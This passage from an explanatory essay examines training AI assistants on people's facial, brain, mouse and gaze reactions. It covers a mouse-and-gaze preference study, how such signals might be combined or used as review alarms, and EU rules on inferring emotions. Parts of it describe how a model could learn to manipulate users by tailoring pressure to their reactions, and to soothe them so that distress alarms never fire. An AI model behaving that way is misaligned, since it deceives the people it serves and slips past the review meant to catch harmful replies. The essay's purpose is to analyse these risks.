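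Sensors would also give a system more information about whom it could influence. In the experiments with simulated users, a few cues in a person's background were enough for a model to target them. A camera recording reactions to each sentence could reveal that one man relaxes when praised and another when told that experts agree with him. If the policy receives those reactions during the conversation, it can adjust its approach before the user makes any deliberate judgement. Engineers could limit this by using the reactions only for later training, but the policy could still learn which kinds of people respond to which kinds of pressure.

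Reactions have one advantage over engagement, because they can show distress that clicks don't. A feed that penalized posts for angering readers would have ranked many of Twitter's political posts lower, but it would also discourage posts about real injustices. Reactions may also be too brief to show whether a person is better off. In the experiment on X, people felt angrier or calmer while they used the site, but the researchers found no significant difference in their emotions after the experiment.

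The language-model experiments used buttons, choices or simulated ratings, not faces or brain signals, so the size of this risk is unknown. To measure it, researchers could train one assistant on decoded reactions and another on ratings, then compare the decisions people make after talking to each. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) is a useful template because its experiments in finance, health and public policy give participants real stakes. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. For the man with the restaurant plan, the second measure would be whether he invests his savings, regardless of how he felt about the conversation.

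## Comparing and combining reactions and ratings

Researchers need a decoder to find out whether reactions contain anything that ratings miss. They must train it on labels they treat as correct, and their choice of label limits what the comparison can show.

### The label problem

Suppose 100 patients like the woman from the clinic each compare two replies, and 80 choose the one that is better for them. Researchers film their faces and build two decoders. The copying decoder reproduces every patient's choice, while the corrective decoder always finds the reply that is better for the patient. If the patients' choices are the labels, the copying decoder scores 100%, but the corrective decoder scores only 80% because its 20 improvements on the patients' choices count as errors.

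Researchers can use the outcome of a task as the label instead. But then the task's designers decide what counts as success, and the person watching may disagree. The face, brain and gaze studies fall into three groups:

| Label | Studies | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own verdict | Faces of people training the Mario character (key presses); EEG of people viewing images ("satisfied" or "unsatisfied"); mouse and gaze of people reading replies (stated preference) | The signal can stand in for a rating |
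| How well the task went | Faces of people watching the taxi (points won or lost); fNIRS of people watching or controlling agents (closeness to a good policy) | The signal contains information about success, as the designers defined it |
| A feature of the material | Faces of people watching videos of failures; EEG of people watching a robot make errors; EEG of people reading positive and negative film reviews | People responded to that feature |

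The drone study had no such labels, because its researchers decided for themselves what each expression was worth.

Using people's own verdicts as labels makes sense if engineers want reactions to substitute for ratings, but it can't show that reactions are better. A perfect score would mean only that a system can infer people's verdicts from their reactions on camera. Researchers could test for an advantage by collecting both reactions and ratings and comparing each with task outcomes. But the tasks so far have been games and simple robot jobs, where a program can calculate the reward and engineers need neither signal.

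### A test against later outcomes

A fairer test would use an outcome defined by neither the reactions nor the ratings. Patients with real letters could each receive one of two replies, chosen at random. A camera would record their reactions, and they would rate the reply straight away. Two months later, when they knew what the scan had shown, they would say whether they regretted getting that reply. A doctor who hadn't seen the ratings would also judge whether the reply had served them well.

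The researchers would then compare patients who had given the same rating. Suppose 200 patients gave their reply four out of five, and the decoder classed 100 as distressed and 100 as calm. If 30 of the distressed patients and 15 of the calm ones later regretted the reply, their faces had given information about regret that their ratings had not. If 20 in each group regretted it, the faces had added nothing, even if the decoder could predict ratings well.

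Illness could produce the same pattern, since patients with bad results may be more frightened at first and have more regrets later, whatever they read. If replies are assigned at random, researchers can check whether, among patients with similar results, the reply that caused more distress also caused more regret.

Regret is also a flawed measure, because it is another rating, given later, and it depends on luck. If false reassurance leads a patient to skip her second scan and she turns out to be healthy, she has nothing to regret. The doctor's verdict is meant to catch such cases. None of the studies in the table ran a test like this.

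### Mouse movements and gaze

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) compares implicit and explicit feedback on chatbot replies. Its dataset covers 1,336 interactions with 59 online workers. The workers picked topics they were likely to have heard of but not to know well, and asked at least three questions about each. In 695 of the interactions, they saw replies from two language models side by side and said which they preferred. In the other 641, they saw one reply at a time.

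About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where they were looking. The researchers used these records to calculate features such as how long a worker spent on each reply and how far they read. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict the worker's preference from these features.

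These signals measure attention rather than emotion. Workers tended to spend longer on the reply they liked and to read more of it, so if the woman from the clinic spent longer on a reply because it frightened her, the model would probably predict that she preferred it.

The researchers also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with DPO. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the models' replies from before and after this training on a scale of 1 to 10.

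| Source of preferences | Correct predictions | Gain in score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the replies only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Workers' stated preferences | | 0.11 |

The three models that used mouse or gaze data also received the lengths of the question and the replies as inputs. Removing the mouse data reduced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and removing the gaze data reduced it by 1.5. Mouse data was most useful for long replies, because workers had to move the mouse to scroll, while gaze data mattered more for short ones. With 695 pairs, chance produces a typical error of about 1.8 points in each figure, so the ranking of mouse and gaze is uncertain.

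The 64.2% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test pairs. With every feature included, accuracy was 60.7%. Part of the improvement over text may also come from the change of model, since the text-only figure came from a neural network. Adding the mouse and gaze features to that network raised its accuracy from 55.5% to 59.0%. The researchers don't report a test on workers left out of training. Some features also covered the time when workers were entering their preferences, so the mouse data may partly reflect the act of rating.

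The best predictor of preferences did not produce the largest gain in DPO training. The researchers emphasise that the gain nearly tripled, from 0.12 to 0.35, which happened when they used mouse data without gaze data. Adding gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because the random forest had fitted noise in the webcam data. Gaze data without mouse data did no better than text.

Training on preferences predicted from mouse data also produced a larger gain than training on the preferences that workers stated. This comparison is the closest the experiment comes to an independent test, because the score came from GPT-4.1-mini and not from either signal. However, a difference in training method could explain the result, so it doesn't establish that mouse data is more informative than the workers' answers. The researchers used a noise-robust form of DPO for the predictions, which gives confident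 predictions more weight, and ordinary DPO for the stated preferences, which came without confidence levels. GPT-4.1-mini's scores also don't show whether the replies helped the people who asked.

A small test with people gave encouraging results for mouse and gaze data. For 30 questions, online workers looked up claims on the internet and then compared replies from one of the language models before and after DPO. When the training used mouse and gaze, they preferred the later version 50% of the time and the earlier one 37% of the time, compared with 29% and 47% when it used text only. The test did not include the mouse-only version, which had the largest gain.

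Ratings of single replies were harder to predict. Mouse, gaze and text together explained only about 5% of the variation in workers' five-point ratings. That limits the method in ordinary chats, where people usually see one reply at a time. The workers also reported how much they knew about each topic before and after the conversation. These reports could show which signal better predicts learning, but Chang and colleagues have not yet analysed them.

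### How much is a weak signal worth?

Information theory offers a way to compare a weak signal with a stronger one. Suppose either of two replies is equally likely to be the better one, and a signal picks the better reply with probability p. The signal then provides

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

measured in bits. A signal that is always right provides 1 bit, and a coin toss provides none.

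| Accuracy | Information per signal |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 bits |
| 64% | 0.057 bits |
| 75% | 0.189 bits |

Raising accuracy from 55% to 64% multiplies the information in each signal by eight. If mouse signals are 64% accurate and ratings are 75% accurate, one rating carries as much information as about 3.3 mouse signals (0.189 bits versus 0.057). The formula from work on robust DPO for how many extra labels noise requires gives nearly the same ratio, 3.2. These ratios apply to large datasets. For a single pair of replies, the majority of three mouse signals is right 70% of the time, and it takes five to reach 75%.

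By this measure, mouse data could easily provide more information in total. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1% to 3% for the share of users who leave feedback such as a thumbs-up. If an app shows 10,000 pairs of replies and gets ratings for 2% of them, the ratings provide about 38 bits and the mouse data about 570.

However, the calculation assumes that both accuracies refer to the same right answer. In the experiment, the mouse predicted what people said they preferred, not which reply was better for them. If a rating is right 75% of the time and the mouse is only a noisy copy of the rating that matches it 64% of the time, the mouse finds the better reply in

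0.64 × 0.75 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 57%

of cases. That is worth only 0.014 bits, so it would take about 13 mouse signals to match one rating. Over 10,000 pairs, the mouse would still provide about 140 bits.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. Suppose that in 80% of pairs each mouse signal is right 70% of the time, but in the other 20% the worse reply is confusing, so people linger over it and each signal is right only 40% of the time. The average is still 64%. If errors were independent, the majority of enough signals would almost always be right. In this example, the majority would pick the better reply in the ordinary pairs and the worse one in the confusing pairs, so its accuracy would level off at about 80%. Ratings have the same weakness when raters share a bias. Adding reactions to ratings helps most when the two are wrong in different cases, but flattering replies may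 well mislead both.

### Adding the signals together

The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum:

reward = (1 − w) × rating + w × reaction

Li and colleagues describe several earlier systems that used similar sums. In one, Broekens gave each facial expression a fixed value and added it to the task reward, and the robot learned faster than from the task reward alone. In another, a robot tutor for preschool children measured valence and engagement from their faces and combined the two using weights its designers had set in advance.

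The result can depend heavily on the weight. Suppose the accurate reply about the scan has a rating of 0.6 and a reaction of −0.4, while the false reassurance has a rating of 0.3 and a reaction of +0.5.

| Weight on reactions | Accurate reply | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The ranking reverses at a weight of 0.25, and neither signal shows whether the right weight is above or below that value. In the robot-arm experiments with EEG, the best weight also differed between studies.

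Even a well-chosen weight treats people unequally. If one patient's face moves twice as much as another's, her reactions count double. At a weight of 0.2, the accurate reply to her would score 0.32 and the false reassurance 0.44, so the assistant would learn to mislead expressive people while telling impassive ones the truth. Rescaling each person's reactions, as in the pulse experiment, could correct for this but would also hide real differences in distress.

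### Inferring one hidden reward

Engineers can instead treat ratings and reactions as separate evidence about one hidden reward and combine them with Bayes' rule. If a rating is right 75% of the time, a reaction is right 64% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the rating is right rises to 84% when the reaction agrees with it and falls to 63% when it doesn't. At these accuracies, one reaction can't overturn a rating, but it can help identify less reliable ratings. Unlike the weighted sum, this method bases its weights on the measured reliability of each signal.

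A model of how people give feedback can also allow for their habits. Li and colleagues mention a method by Loftin and colleagues that models how each trainer teaches, so it can learn even when the trainer says nothing. For example, silence from someone who only criticises suggests approval. A model of reactions could similarly give little weight to the blank face of someone who rarely shows emotion.

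The method fails if the signals measure different things. Suppose a doctor who is right 95% of the time prefers an accurate reply about a scan to a false one, but six patients relax when they read the false one. The doctor's verdict gives odds of 19 to 1 for the accurate reply. Each patient's reaction gives odds of 16 to 9 for the false one, so six give about 32 to 1. Combining these odds would give the false reply a 62% chance of being better. But the patients all relaxed for the same reason, and their relief was evidence that the reply was comforting, not that it was accurate.

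Engineers could model two separate hidden quantities, such as comfort and quality, and use each signal to estimate the one it measures. Relief would then no longer count as accuracy, but someone would have to decide how much comfort should count. To estimate how reliable each signal is, engineers also need cases where they already know the right answer, which brings back the label problem.

### Using reactions as an alarm

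Developers could also use reactions only to select replies for review. If a user seemed distressed, the app would ask them for a considered rating or send the reply to an expert, and only the resulting judgment would count toward the assistant's reward. The patient who tenses at an accurate warning would trigger a review, but the reviewer could mark the reply as good.

A decoder far too unreliable to set a reward can still save reviewers a lot of reading. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the decoder flags 60% of the harmful replies and 10% of the others. Reviewers would then read 125 flagged replies, of which 30 are harmful and 95 are not. If they read 125 replies at random, they would find about six harmful ones.

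The 20 harmful replies that the alarm misses probably include most of those that did harm by pleasing people. False reassurance about the scan causes no distress, so nobody would review it. An assistant that could lose reward only after an alarm would also learn to avoid alarms, for example by soothing people.

Randomly checking some replies to calm users would reduce this problem. Checking 5% of the 875 replies without an alarm would mean reading another 44 and would find, on average, one of the 20. Engineers would have to count each checked reply 20 times in training to make up for the unchecked ones. Otherwise, the data would contain far too many distressing conversations.

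Santaniello and colleagues did something slightly similar in their fNIRS experiment, using brain signals to choose which stored actions the robot should learn from more often. No one reviewed the chosen actions, so the experiment didn't test an alarm.

Requests for ratings also interrupt people. Chang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that frequent requests can make users less satisfied, so an app with many false alarms might annoy users and lead them to answer carelessly.

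### Cost, coverage and consent

| Signal | Cost | Who can supply it | How people differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered rating | High; the workers who checked facts earned $1.60 or $2 for about ten minutes | Anyone willing to answer, though few users volunteer | Some give high scores to everything |
| Mouse movement | Almost nothing once the software exists | Most people on a computer, but not on a phone | Reading and scrolling habits |
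| Face or gaze on a webcam | Low for equipment, but gaze needs calibration | People willing to turn on a camera | Some faces show little |
| EEG or fNIRS | High; each person needs a headset | So far, mostly volunteers in laboratories | Decoders often need data from each new person |

Sensors lose data in everyday conditions. Li and colleagues discarded the videos of 31 museum visitors because something covered their faces or because they were talking or chewing gum. Reading habits also vary widely. Some workers in the mouse-and-gaze study read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some barely read the reply.

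Reactions can also include people whom ratings miss. Santaniello and colleagues point out that systems relying on speech or movement can exclude people with motor or speech impairments, who might be able to give feedback through brain signals. For someone who can't press a button, brain signals should be compared with having no feedback rather than with ratings.

Recorded reactions may reveal far more than a person's opinion of the reply, including signs of illness or a private worry, whereas people who give a rating choose what to disclose. Companies can record mouse movements without a camera or any other visible sign. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, kept no video and removed the workers' account numbers from the published data. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track users' mouse or eye movements without consent.

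Asking for consent properly may change the signal. The museum study suggests that some people will exaggerate their expressions if a company explains exactly how it will use their faces. Without that explanation, however, their consent means little.

### EU law on inferring emotions at work

The European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025), the ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission approved non-binding draft guidelines on how to apply it.

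Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace applies to both physical and virtual workplaces, and it protects contractors, trainees and the self-employed as well as employees. It therefore probably covers people paid to rate chatbot replies from home. The inferences must be drawn from biometric data, which includes facial expressions, voice, heartbeat, EEG, eye movements and typing rhythm. Emotions under the ban include satisfaction, surprise, amusement and disgust.

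The table applies the guidelines to a company that pays raters to help train an assistant.

| What the company does | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Infers from raters' faces or EEG whether a reply pleased them | Banned |
| Infers emotions from the words that raters write | Outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |
| Tracks where raters look, without inferring emotions | Outside the ban |
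| Detects that raters are tired | Outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Uses sensors to monitor raters' general stress | Banned, even to protect their well-being |
| Infers the emotions of customers at home | Outside this ban, but classed as high-risk |

The rule on stress limits how a company can test whether distressed labellers come to prefer soothing replies. The company could ask labellers how they feel, but it couldn't measure their stress with a wristband. The medical and safety exceptions are narrow, covering uses such as certified medical devices and the protection of life and health. Employers can't reuse data collected under these exceptions for other purposes, such as training a reward model.

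The article has no exception for consent, so a rater's agreement wouldn't make the practice legal. The ban exists because of the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may find it hard to refuse. The Act also cites doubts about whether such systems are reliable across cultures, situations and individuals.

Calling the decoder's output a "reward" would probably not avoid the ban, since the European Commission says developers can't get around it by calling an emotion an attitude. It is harder to say whether the ban covers a system that predicts from gaze which reply a rater will choose, because the system might be inferring satisfaction, an intention to choose, or neither. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* argues that it is unclear whether the ban covers intentions, although the Dutch data protection authority thinks it does. It is also unclear how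 the ban applies to a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function.

The Act gives scientists more freedom because it exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and development before a product goes on the market. Most experiments with faces and brain signals would probably qualify. But the exemption for product development excludes tests in real-world conditions, and a company that builds a decoder for its own use can count as having put it into service. A decoder that scores paid raters' reactions every day to improve a commercial assistant would therefore be hard to defend as research.

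Data protection law applies in every case. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection rules by using AI to analyse employees' and customers' emotions from their voices. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions.

The ban gives companies a reason to collect reactions from customers instead of paid raters, because this article protects customers less. The Act's separate bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may still apply. The workplace ban would not cover an app that read the woman's face at home, but it would probably cover the same feature in an assistant that her employer provided.
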